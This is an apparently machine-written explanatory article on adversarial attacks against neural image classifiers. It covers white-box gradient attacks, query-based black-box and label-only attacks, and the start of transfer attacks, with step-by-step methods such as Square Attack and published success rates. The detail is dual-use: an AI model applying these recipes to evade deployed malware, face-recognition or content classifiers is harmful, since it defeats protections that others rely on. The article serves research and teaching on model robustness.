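# Black-box and transfer attacks on neural networks, and what knowledge of the target's internals adds

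## What can an attacker know about a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training adjusts on examples until the function gives good answers. Neural networks label photographs, match faces, flag malicious files and write text. Since about 2013, researchers have known that they can often turn a network's right answer into a wrong one by changing the input so slightly that a person would not notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the model the attacker wants to mislead is called the target.

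Attackers differ in how much access they have to the target network. Some have a full copy, including the weights, and can calculate directly how to change an input to cause an error. Others can only send inputs to the target over the internet and see its outputs. Others build the attack on a different network, without querying the target, in the hope that it will work on both. An attack that uses the target's weights is a white-box attack, and the other two kinds are black-box attacks. Both white-box and black-box attacks can succeed, so neural networks are a good place to study how much one party gains from a model of another's inner workings when exploiting it, and how much it could do with only feedback or general knowledge of the task. An experimenter can withhold the inner model from the attacker and measure the difference.

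### From picture to gradient

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that much of the early work used, has grey pictures of 28 × 28 pixels, so each input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels, with three values per pixel, is a list of 268,203 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for every possible label, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the label with the highest probability.

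The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on one input whose correct label is known. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 100%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training lowers the loss by making small changes to the weights. To find the direction of those changes, the software computes a gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would change with each weight.

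An attacker can use the same method but hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel. The result is the gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ is the picture and $y$ is its correct label. It has one entry per pixel, and a positive entry means that brightening that pixel by a small amount raises the loss. The usual way to compute this gradient works backwards through every layer of the network, so it requires the weights.

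### Measuring an attack

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example in the usual way, as a natural-looking input that the network gets wrong even though it is so close to a real input that the two look identical. Experiments need a numerical limit on how far apart the two inputs can be. The most common choice is to cap the change to any single pixel. If $\delta$ is the change to the image, the attacker must keep $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where ε is the perturbation budget. Some researchers instead cap the overall length of $\delta$ (the $\ell_2$ norm), which lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest stay the same.

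The size of ε often causes confusion because it is reported on different scales. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 0.3 is a fraction of the full range from black to white, while the 8 is a number of brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.03 of the range. The CIFAR-10 budget is therefore roughly a tenth of the MNIST one. The larger budget is workable on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label reliably.

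The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attacker makes the target err. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. They also note that evaluations normally start from pictures the target gets right. Targeted attacks are harder. Many papers report accuracy under attack instead of the success rate, and the two usually do not add up to 100%. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 45.8% under their strongest white-box attack. The attack therefore succeeded on 41.5 of every 87.3 pictures the network had got right, a success rate of about 48%. Subtracting 45.8 from 100 gives 54%, which is too high because it includes pictures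 the network mislabels without an attack.

### The first attacks

Long before anyone attacked deep networks, spammers evaded filters by misspelling suspicious words or adding innocent ones. The early theory of such evasion covered only linear classifiers and some closely related ones. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017) extended it to any classifier whose output changes smoothly with its input, including neural networks, by following the gradient of that output.

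Biggio and colleagues mainly studied a detector of malicious PDF files, which classified each file by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in it. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords. When the detector was a linear model set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files, an attacker with full knowledge of it could nearly always get a malicious file past it with 5 to 10 additions. A second attacker had neither the trained detector nor its training data, and knew only the type of model and the keyword features. This attacker collected 100 other files, labelled them by querying the detector, trained a substitute on them, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files were only slightly less likely to get past the real detector than those made with full knowledge.

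The attack in that experiment did about as well when the attacker used the true labels of the 100 files instead of querying the detector, since the detector was right about nearly all of them. In this small case, neither the target's internals nor its answers contributed much, and general knowledge of the task was almost enough.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) then attacked deep networks. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They picked a wrong label $l$ for a picture $x$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network return $l$. They couldn't find the smallest change exactly, so they used an optimiser to minimise $c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, l)$ and searched for a value of the constant $c$ that gave a small change and still produced the wrong label. The method worked on every network and every picture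 they tried. They made AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, label a series of pictures "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel, which is less than two brightness levels out of 255.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST. Adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1, some sixteen times larger, left the digits barely legible to a person, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and the attacker's problem is to find a direction that causes errors. They also found that many of their adversarial examples misled networks other than the one they had attacked, which researchers now call transfer.

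### Internals, feedback and prior knowledge

Biggio and colleagues listed what an attacker might know: all or part of the training data, how real objects are converted into numerical features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model itself, and the labels the model gives to inputs the attacker chooses. These items fall into three categories. The trained model belongs to the target's *internals*, which include its weights, architecture, gradients and internal activations. The labels are *feedback*, meaning whatever the target returns for an input. Everything else is *prior knowledge*, which the attacker has before any contact with the target, such as what digits or PDF files look like, what data was probably in the training set, and how people usually build such models.

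The standard terms don't cleanly separate knowledge of a model's internals from knowledge of its training data. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and puts an attacker who has the weights but not the data in an intermediate "gray-box" class. This distinction doesn't suit adversarial examples well, because computing the gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ requires the weights, the image and its label, but not the training data. Below, "white-box" means access to the internals.

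An attacker with enough of one kind of knowledge can also derive another. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale measured in queries, where a query is one input that the attacker sends to the target to see its answer. With unlimited queries, the attacker learns the whole function, so knowing the weights would add nothing about its behaviour. At the other end, the attacker makes no queries but knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm. Głuch and Urbanke have to withhold the training set, because if the learning algorithm involved no randomness, an attacker who had the set could retrain the target and get an exact copy, including its weights.

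In practice, an attacker's access depends on how the model is deployed. Most of the situations below come from Suya and colleagues.

| What the attacker gets | Where this happens |
|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and gradients | A model whose developer has released it for download; a developer testing its own system |
| A score for every label | A model that runs on the attacker's own computer inside a secure enclave, which encrypts the weights but not the answers |
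| Scores for the few likeliest labels | Google's Cloud Vision service, which chooses among tens of thousands of labels |
| The final label only | A face-recognition check that returns "match" or "no match" |
| Nothing before the attack itself | A malware filter on a victim's machine, which the attacker cannot query |

The middle rows of the table describe realistic attacks. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports targeted adversarial examples against Google Cloud Vision. The table leaves out the number of queries an attacker can make, which also matters. The owner of an enclave can query the model inside it for as long as they like. A cloud service charges for each query, limits the rate, and may flag a customer who sends ten thousand nearly identical pictures.

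Suya and colleagues grade an attacker's prior knowledge by how much data the attacker has and how far it overlaps with the target's training data. Many published attacks that make no queries rely on a ready-made network trained on the same data as the target, which Suya and colleagues rightly count as substantial prior knowledge, acquired indirectly. They found no published attack for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although this is probably the most common situation for real attackers. Reported success rates for attacks without queries may therefore overstate how well they work in practice.

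An attacker can also know something about the gradient without seeing it. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, much as they tend to have similar colours. They treat this knowledge as a resource separate from queries that lets an attacker do more with each query.

### The white-box attack, step by step

Every other attack gets its score by comparison with the white-box one. NIST gives the reason for studying it even where no real attacker has such access: it tests a system against the worst case. The simplest version comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

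$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once and uses only the sign of each entry. To raise the loss, the attacker brightens each pixel by the full budget ε if its gradient is positive and darkens it by ε if its gradient is negative.

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows why this does so much damage. It takes a grey picture of 100 × 100 pixels, multiplies each of the 10,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". One picture of a cat scores 2. With the standard conversion from score to probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, the classifier puts 88% on "cat", and the loss is 0.13.

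Now let ε = 0.03, just under 8 brightness levels out of 255, and suppose that no pixel is so close to pure black or pure white that it has no room to move. The gradient of the loss at each pixel works out as −0.12 times the weight, so every entry has the same size, about 0.0012, and the opposite sign to its weight. FGSM therefore darkens each pixel whose weight is positive by 0.03 and brightens each pixel whose weight is negative by 0.03. A single pixel changes the score by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 10,000 changes push the same way:

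$$10{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.01 = 3$$

The score falls from 2 to −1, the probability of "cat" falls from 88% to 27%, and the answer flips to "dog". Any ε above 0.02 would have flipped the answer.

Suppose the attacker does not know the weights and moves each pixel up or down by 0.03 on the toss of a coin. Each pixel still changes the score by 0.0003, but now about half the changes raise it and half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of pixels:

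$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.03 \times 0.01 = 0.03$$

The score ends up around 1.97 or 2.03. The effect is a hundred times smaller for the same budget. To flip the answer by luck, the coin tosses would have to land 67 standard deviations out, which will not happen.

Goodfellow and colleagues put the same argument in general form. For $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the best change within the budget shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows in proportion to $n$ while the cap on each pixel stays fixed, so a classifier with enough inputs is vulnerable to changes that are tiny everywhere. (With weights of the same size, the attack would shift the score of a 100-pixel picture by only 0.03.) In the toy classifier, everything on the far side of one flat boundary is an adversarial example, and the boundary is only 0.02 per pixel away. Random noise misses it because noise hardly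 moves the picture in that direction. This account corrected an earlier guess by Szegedy and colleagues, who had pictured adversarial examples as small pockets scattered through the space of possible pictures, hard to hit by random sampling.

For a linear classifier, no change within the budget does more harm than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that told 3s from 7s on MNIST, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work on them too, and it mostly does. With the same budget, an early deep network for MNIST got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM at ε = 0.3 cut an ordinarily trained MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

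Still, a deep network is not a linear classifier. In the toy example the signs are the same for every picture, while in a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, and a direction that was right at the start can be wrong by the time the picture has moved the full distance. Mądry and colleagues even found damaging changes that pointed partly *against* the gradient at the original picture. The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

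$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ is projection. When the budget caps the change to each pixel, projection takes any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε and moves it back to the limit. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, as Ilyas and colleagues set out, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of the gradient's signs. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the whole run from several starting points, keeping the result that is worst for the network. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of 2 brightness levels with a total budget of 8. The steps add up to 14, more than the budget, so the path has room to change direction.

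The extra steps matter most against a defended network. Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained the CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, meaning they trained it on adversarial examples so that it would resist them. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0%, and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%.

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the runs ended at many different places with almost the same loss. But PGD depends on the gradient it follows, and some networks have misleading gradients even though they have many adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. The neural networks in the PDF experiments had a mild form of it. They looked sturdier than the other models because their output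 was nearly flat around most malicious files, which left the attacker no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues got the white-box attack to work by adding a term that used prior knowledge of legitimate files to pull the altered file towards typical ones.

In the toy classifier, the attacker's whole advantage over random noise was a list of 10,000 signs. An attacker who has the weights can read the signs directly from them. One who can only query the target might work out the signs from its answers, though this takes some number of queries. An attacker who can do neither might find that another classifier, trained by someone else for the same task, has mostly the same signs. For an image classifier, an experiment can measure how much the target's internals, its feedback and the attacker's prior knowledge each contribute. The experiment keeps the target, the images and ε the same, removes one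 of the three, and measures how far the success rate falls and how many queries it takes to restore it.

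## How does an attacker succeed from the target's answers alone?

An attacker who lacks the weights can't compute the gradient of the loss directly, but can estimate it by querying the target. If the target returns a score for every label, the attacker can compute the loss for the original picture and for a slightly altered copy, and see whether the alteration raised it. Attacks that use these scores are called score-based. Label-only attacks, also known as decision-based or hard-label attacks, use only the target's final answer.

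### One pixel at a time

For a small step of size $h$ in a direction $v$, the slope of the loss is roughly the change in the loss divided by the size of the step:

$$\langle \nabla_x L(x,y),\, v\rangle \approx \frac{L(x+hv,\,y)-L(x,\,y)}{h}$$

This is the finite-difference method. If $v$ changes only one pixel value, the slope is that value's entry in the gradient. Smaller steps give more accurate slopes in principle, but if the step is too small, noise and rounding hide the difference, so attackers have to tune the step size.

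Repeating this for every value in the picture gives the full gradient but takes many queries. Inception v3 is a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and it takes 268,203 numbers as input. Ilyas and colleagues point out that one full gradient therefore requires 268,204 queries, one for the original picture and one for each number. PGD needs a fresh gradient at every step. ZOO, which Chen and colleagues published in 2017, was the first attack on a neural network to follow a gradient measured this way. It queries on both sides of each value, which takes about half a million queries for a picture of moderate size, according to *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019). ZOO's shortcuts reduced the number of queries, but an attack on an ImageNet classifier still took hundreds of thousands.

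In the toy classifier from the white-box example, the cat picture scores 2, and changing one pixel by the full budget of 0.03 in the right direction lowers the score by 0.0003. The attacker queries the unchanged picture, brightens one pixel by 0.03 and queries again. If the score rises, the pixel's weight is positive and the attacker darkens it instead; otherwise the attacker keeps the change. Each pixel takes one query. The score has to fall by slightly more than 2, which requires changing 6,667 pixels, so the attack needs 6,668 queries including the one for the unchanged picture, while an attacker who has the weights needs none.

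Now suppose the attacker knows which blocks of 100 neighbouring pixels have weights that share a sign, but not what the sign is for any block. Brightening a whole block moves the score by 0.03, so one query reveals the sign of all 100 weights. Moving 67 blocks the right way lowers the score by 2.01, and 68 queries are enough. The block pattern could hold for every classifier of this type, and an attacker could have learned it from any of them.

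### A rough gradient is enough

Real attacks also save queries by settling for a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues tested how poor it can be by running FGSM on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures with a deliberately spoiled gradient. They kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the entries, chose the other signs at random, and moved every value by ε = 0.05, which is about 13 brightness levels out of 255. The classifier then got more than 60% of the pictures wrong. Half of the random signs come out right by luck, so about 60% of all the signs were correct, compared with 50% for pure noise. (The pictures were a random sample, so the classifier may have mislabelled some of them without any attack.)

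The toy classifier shows why this works. The effects of randomly guessed signs nearly cancel, so an attacker who knows a fifth of the signs and guesses the rest gets about a fifth of the full effect. If an attacker with the full gradient could flip a picture with a budget of 0.01, this attacker needs a budget of about 0.05. Many photographs are close enough to a wrong answer for that to succeed.

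Some gradient signs matter more to the attack than others. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but gave the attacker the signs of the largest gradient entries. When the signs of the top 30% of entries were correct, each network misclassified about 70% of the images.

An attacker can't ask for the largest entries, but can get a rough gradient cheaply by measuring slopes along random directions, each of which changes every pixel at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the paper that reported the attack on Google Cloud Vision, used a version called natural evolution strategies, or NES. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, write out the estimate it uses, which in the notation here is

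$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{n/2}\big[L(x+\sigma u_k,\,y)-L(x-\sigma u_k,\,y)\big]\,u_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, $\sigma$ is a small step, and each $u_k$ is a random direction. The attacker tries each direction and its opposite, then adds the direction to the estimate $\hat g$ in proportion to the difference in loss between them. The attacker then takes a PGD step along $\hat g$ as if it were the real gradient.

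### The limit when nothing is known

Each measured slope gives one equation about the gradient. After 1,000 measurements on Inception v3, the attacker has 1,000 equations for 268,203 unknowns, and infinitely many gradients satisfy them all. The least-squares method picks the shortest of these. Ilyas and colleagues proved that when there are far fewer measurements than unknowns, the NES estimate lines up with the true gradient almost exactly as well as the least-squares estimate. They then used a known statistical result, that least squares has the smallest error among estimates that fit every measurement, to show that NES is close to the best possible.

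Measurements along $k$ random directions capture, on average, a share $k/d$ of the gradient's squared length, where $d$ is the number of input values. The estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is therefore about $\sqrt{k/d}$. On Inception v3 that is 0.06 for 1,000 directions and typically 0.002 for a single one. The estimate still works because the attack takes many steps and the true gradient changes little between them. The useful part of each estimate adds up, while the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel.

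The proof assumes that the gradient could be any list of numbers. Real gradients are more predictable, and Ilyas and colleagues measured two regularities, which they call priors. The first is that the gradient changes little between steps. When an NES attack takes a small step, the gradients before and after it have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The second is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. When the researchers averaged real gradients over square tiles, the result still pointed in much the same direction. Tiles 5 pixels on a side cut the number of unknowns by a factor of about 25.

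The attack uses both regularities by borrowing from the bandit problem, in which a player choosing among slot machines learns only the payoff of the one just played. The attacker keeps a running guess of the gradient, with one entry per tile. In each round, the attacker nudges the guess slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, using one query on each to see which version raises the loss more. The attacker then moves the guess towards the better version, takes a small step along it to change the picture, and carries the guess over to the new picture instead of starting again.

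Ilyas and colleagues ran the attacks on Inception v3 under a cap on the change to any pixel, with 10,000 pictures and at most 10,000 queries for each:

| Attack | Average queries when it succeeded | Failure rate | Average queries on the pictures where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandits, successive steps only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Bandits, successive steps and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |

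The averages in the second column leave out failures, which makes an attack that fails on hard pictures look more efficient than it is. The bandit attack that uses only successive steps has a slightly higher average than NES, but only because it succeeds on difficult pictures where NES fails. On the pictures where NES succeeded, this bandit attack needed 30% fewer queries. If every failed attack used its full 10,000 queries, the averages over all pictures would be about 3,570 for NES and 1,530 for bandits with both priors.

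Du and colleagues got a similar benefit from tiling in attacks that start from a plain grey picture and whose result needn't look like anything. They estimated the gradient for one small region and repeated it across the whole picture, which cut the queries by at least half. They needed 1,701 queries on average to turn a grey picture into one that Inception v3 assigned to the class they chose, and every attempt succeeded.

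### Searching without a gradient

The least-squares limit applies to gradient estimates, which an attacker doesn't necessarily need. When the change to each pixel is capped at ε, FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components. Moon and colleagues ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 network until it stopped improving, and found that most pixels had ended up at +ε or −ε from the original. The attacker's task then becomes choosing between +ε and −ε for each pixel, which doesn't require measuring the gradient accurately or tuning a step size.

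SignHunter, the attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, starts from a random guess of all the signs. It flips every sign and keeps the flip if the loss goes up. It then does the same with each half of the signs, each quarter, and so on down to single values. If the guess happened to be right for the first 5,000 pixels of the toy classifier and wrong for the rest, SignHunter would have all 10,000 signs after three flips. The errors in a random guess are usually more scattered, but on a simple MNIST network the attack still needed only 12 queries on average. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly present it as using no prior knowledge of the data, though flipping long runs of adjacent values together works best when neighbours share a sign.

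Moon and colleagues explicitly build this regularity into their attack. They divide the picture into large blocks, choose whichever of +ε or −ε raises the loss more for each block, then split each block into four and repeat. Most of their attacks succeeded before the blocks became small.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use an even simpler search. Their attack makes a random change, queries the target, and keeps the change if it helps. For a picture 299 pixels wide and a limit of 10,000 queries, it works like this:

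1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, and separately for red, green and blue, shift the values by +ε or −ε at random. Query the target.
2. Choose a square at a random position. At the start the square covers 5% of the picture, so it is 67 pixels on a side.
3. For each colour, toss a coin and set the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original picture.
4. Query the target. If the correct label's lead over the next-best label has shrunk, keep the new square. Otherwise put the old values back.
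5. Repeat from step 2 until the target gives a wrong label or the queries run out. The square's area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and four more times after that, until the square is 4 pixels on a side.

Every query tests a picture that already uses nearly the whole budget. Most classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, which slide small square filters across the picture. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. In their tests on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05, the full attack succeeded on every picture with an average of 73 queries. The average rose to 401 when each step instead changed the same number of pixels scattered at random, with a separate sign for each.

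They also compared the attack with competing attacks on Inception v3, using 1,000 images, the same ε and the same limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts again include only successful attacks.

| Attack | What it takes for granted | Average queries | Median queries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Neighbouring pixels and successive steps have similar gradients | 957 | 218 | 3.4% |
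| Moon and colleagues | Changes of ±ε are best; neighbours share a sign | 722 | 237 | 1.5% |
| SignHunter | Only the signs of the gradient matter | 471 | 95 | 1.0% |
| Square Attack | Changes of ±ε are best; stripes and squares upset convolutional filters | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |

On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, Square Attack's successes took a median of one query. At least half of them therefore needed only the random stripes, and in those cases the attacker used the target's answer just to confirm that the attack had worked.

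Starting with stripes assumes that the target has a common architecture, because the attacker can't see the target's internals to check. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports later results for Square Attack on Inception v3 and on a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and has no sliding filters of the usual kind. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of pictures for both networks, but the median rose from 31 queries on Inception v3 to 102 on the transformer. The paper attributes the increase to the stripes, which work less well on transformers. The averages were close, at 221 and 204 queries, so the poor start mattered most on easy pictures that would otherwise have taken very few queries.

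The same paper's new attack needed more queries on average than Square Attack, a random search from 2019. It did better on the hardest 5% of pictures, where Square Attack averaged 2,779 queries. Those pictures account for more than half of Square Attack's total queries.

### When the target returns only a label

An attacker who sees only labels, not scores, learns nothing from most queries. In the toy classifier, random noise barely moves the cat picture's score, so the answer is "cat" every time. The attacker could repeat this ten thousand times without learning a single sign. Queries are informative only near the decision boundary, where the target switches from one label to another. There, a tiny nudge can tip the answer either way, so the attacker can tell from the label whether the nudge was towards "cat" or "dog".

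Label-only attacks begin with a picture that the target already misclassifies, however distorted, and try to bring it closer to the original while the answer stays wrong. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, were the first to make this work on large image classifiers. Their Boundary Attack starts from random noise or, for a targeted attack, from a real picture of the class the attacker wants. Each step moves the picture in a random direction that keeps it the same distance from the original, then slightly towards the original. If the target still gives a wrong answer, the attacker keeps the new picture. Otherwise, the attacker tries another direction.

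The attack also uses the answers to set its step size. Close up, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the sideways steps should land on the wrong-answer side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curves, and the attacker shortens them. The attack ends when it can no longer get closer to the original input.

The Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks of its day. On ResNet-50, the size of its typical change was between those of DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. But it needed far more queries. Averaged over 20 pictures, it ran the network about 1,200,000 times, while DeepFool ran it 7 times and computed 37 gradients. The Boundary Attack used much of its query total on the last refinements. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people could clearly recognise a tiger cat in a picture that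 the network still labelled a Dalmatian.

The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking does little to stop it. Defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the network's output, had cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack needed only slightly larger changes on a distilled MNIST network than on an ordinary one. They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the top name each returned. These attacks succeeded, though most of the changes were much larger than on the ImageNet networks, and some were slightly noticeable.

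The Boundary Attack discards most of the information in the target's answers, because a rejected step has no influence on the choice of the next. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) introduced a method that combines the answers to estimate which way the boundary faces. The attack starts from a wrongly labelled picture and repeats the following steps in each round.

The attacker first finds the boundary by binary search: query the point halfway between the current picture and the original, keep the half where the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the gap by a factor of about a thousand. At the boundary, the attacker queries $B$ copies of the picture, each with a tiny random change $u_b$, and records $\phi_b = +1$ if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimated direction is

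$$\hat g \propto \sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the recorded values. Subtracting it corrects for the picture being slightly to one side of the boundary, as *Back in Black* (2021) explains. The formula is close to the NES estimate, with +1 or −1 in place of a measured slope. The attacker then steps along $\hat g$, deeper into the wrong-answer region, and searches back towards the original picture. If the estimate was good, the new boundary point is closer than the old one. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), the steps shrink and the number of sampled copies grows as the attack goes on, because the remaining improvements are smaller and need a better estimate. With equal numbers of queries, HopSkipJump found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack.

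Replacing slopes with signs costs surprisingly little. With exact slopes along $q$ random directions at right angles to each other, the squared cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient averages $q/d$. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, show that with signs alone it averages

$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\Big)$$

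which is about 64% as much when $q$ is large. An attacker could make up for the loss by measuring about 57% more directions. That can't explain the gap in practice, which *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts at dozens of queries for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for label-only ones. The more likely reason is that a score-based attacker can test any change anywhere and see at once whether it helped. A label-only attacker has to work at the boundary, starts there with a badly distorted picture, and pays for the way back.

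### Where the savings come from

Xu and colleagues compared their own label-only attacks with 13 earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Their basic attack, ARS-OPT, looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest to the original picture. It uses momentum, so each step also takes account of earlier ones. They also tested versions with two kinds of prior knowledge. One draws its random directions as 56 × 56 pixel pictures and enlarges them, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 9,408. The other takes gradients from surrogates, networks that the attacker owns and can read in full, and includes them among the directions to test. The table gives the average length ($\ell_2$ norm) of the change needed to make Inception-v4, a successor of Inception v3, give any wrong label.

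| Label-only attack | After 2,000 queries | After 4,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 26.31 | 11.65 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 |
| ARS-OPT with small pictures | 25.02 | 10.38 | 3.92 |
| ARS-OPT with gradients from two surrogates | 9.91 | 4.41 | 3.05 |

A change of 44.53 spread evenly over the picture would shift each value by about 22 brightness levels out of 255, which is easy to see, while a change of 3.05 would shift each value by 1.5 levels. The last row has the smallest changes in the comparison for untargeted attacks on this network.

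The better search method in ARS-OPT made little difference by itself. It was slightly behind HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries and 20% ahead after 10,000. Adding the assumption that neighbouring pixels behave alike cut the change to the image by more than half at 4,000 queries. QEBA, a 2020 attack that also uses small pictures, got the change down to 3.66 after 10,000 queries without momentum, which was smaller than ARS-OPT achieved with a similar assumption.

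Targeted attacks are harder, and the methods rank differently. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT with small pictures produced the smallest change, 7.38, compared with 19.52 for HopSkipJump. Gradients from two surrogates were less useful here and left the change at 12.32. A surrogate's gradient towards a particular wrong label seems to be a weaker guide to the target model than its gradient away from the right one.

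Label-only attacks that cap the change to each pixel also rely on prior knowledge. RayS (2020) works much like SignHunter, but with distances instead of scores. It flips blocks of signs, uses binary search to find how far the picture must move in the new direction before the label changes, and keeps the flip if that distance is shorter. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that attacks of this type approach FGSM if they have enough queries. The paper also improves the starting point, since RayS starts with all signs positive for every picture. Its attack separates the original picture into coarse patterns and fine texture, and builds a first direction from the patterns to which image classifiers are generally most sensitive. This takes no queries, and the direction is closer to the true gradient signs than a random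 one. Liu and colleagues report that the complete attack beats earlier label-only attacks, most clearly when queries are scarce.

All of these shortcuts would work on a target the attacker had never encountered, provided it resembled the networks they were designed for. The attacker uses queries to learn what is particular to the target, and prior knowledge leaves less to learn. Results with surrogates show how much this resemblance matters. Xu and colleagues attacked Inception-v4 using a close relative, Inception-ResNet-v2, as the surrogate, and the change after 4,000 queries fell from 24.24 to 6.31. When the target was a Swin Transformer and the surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it fell only from 20.04 to 12.77. Adding a transformer as a second surrogate lowered it to 6.11.

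## Why does an attack built on one network work on another?

The surrogates in Xu and colleagues' attacks only suggested directions for the queries to test. A transfer attack doesn't use these queries. The attacker makes an adversarial example on a surrogate, sends it to the target once, and relies on both networks failing on the same input.

### One submission

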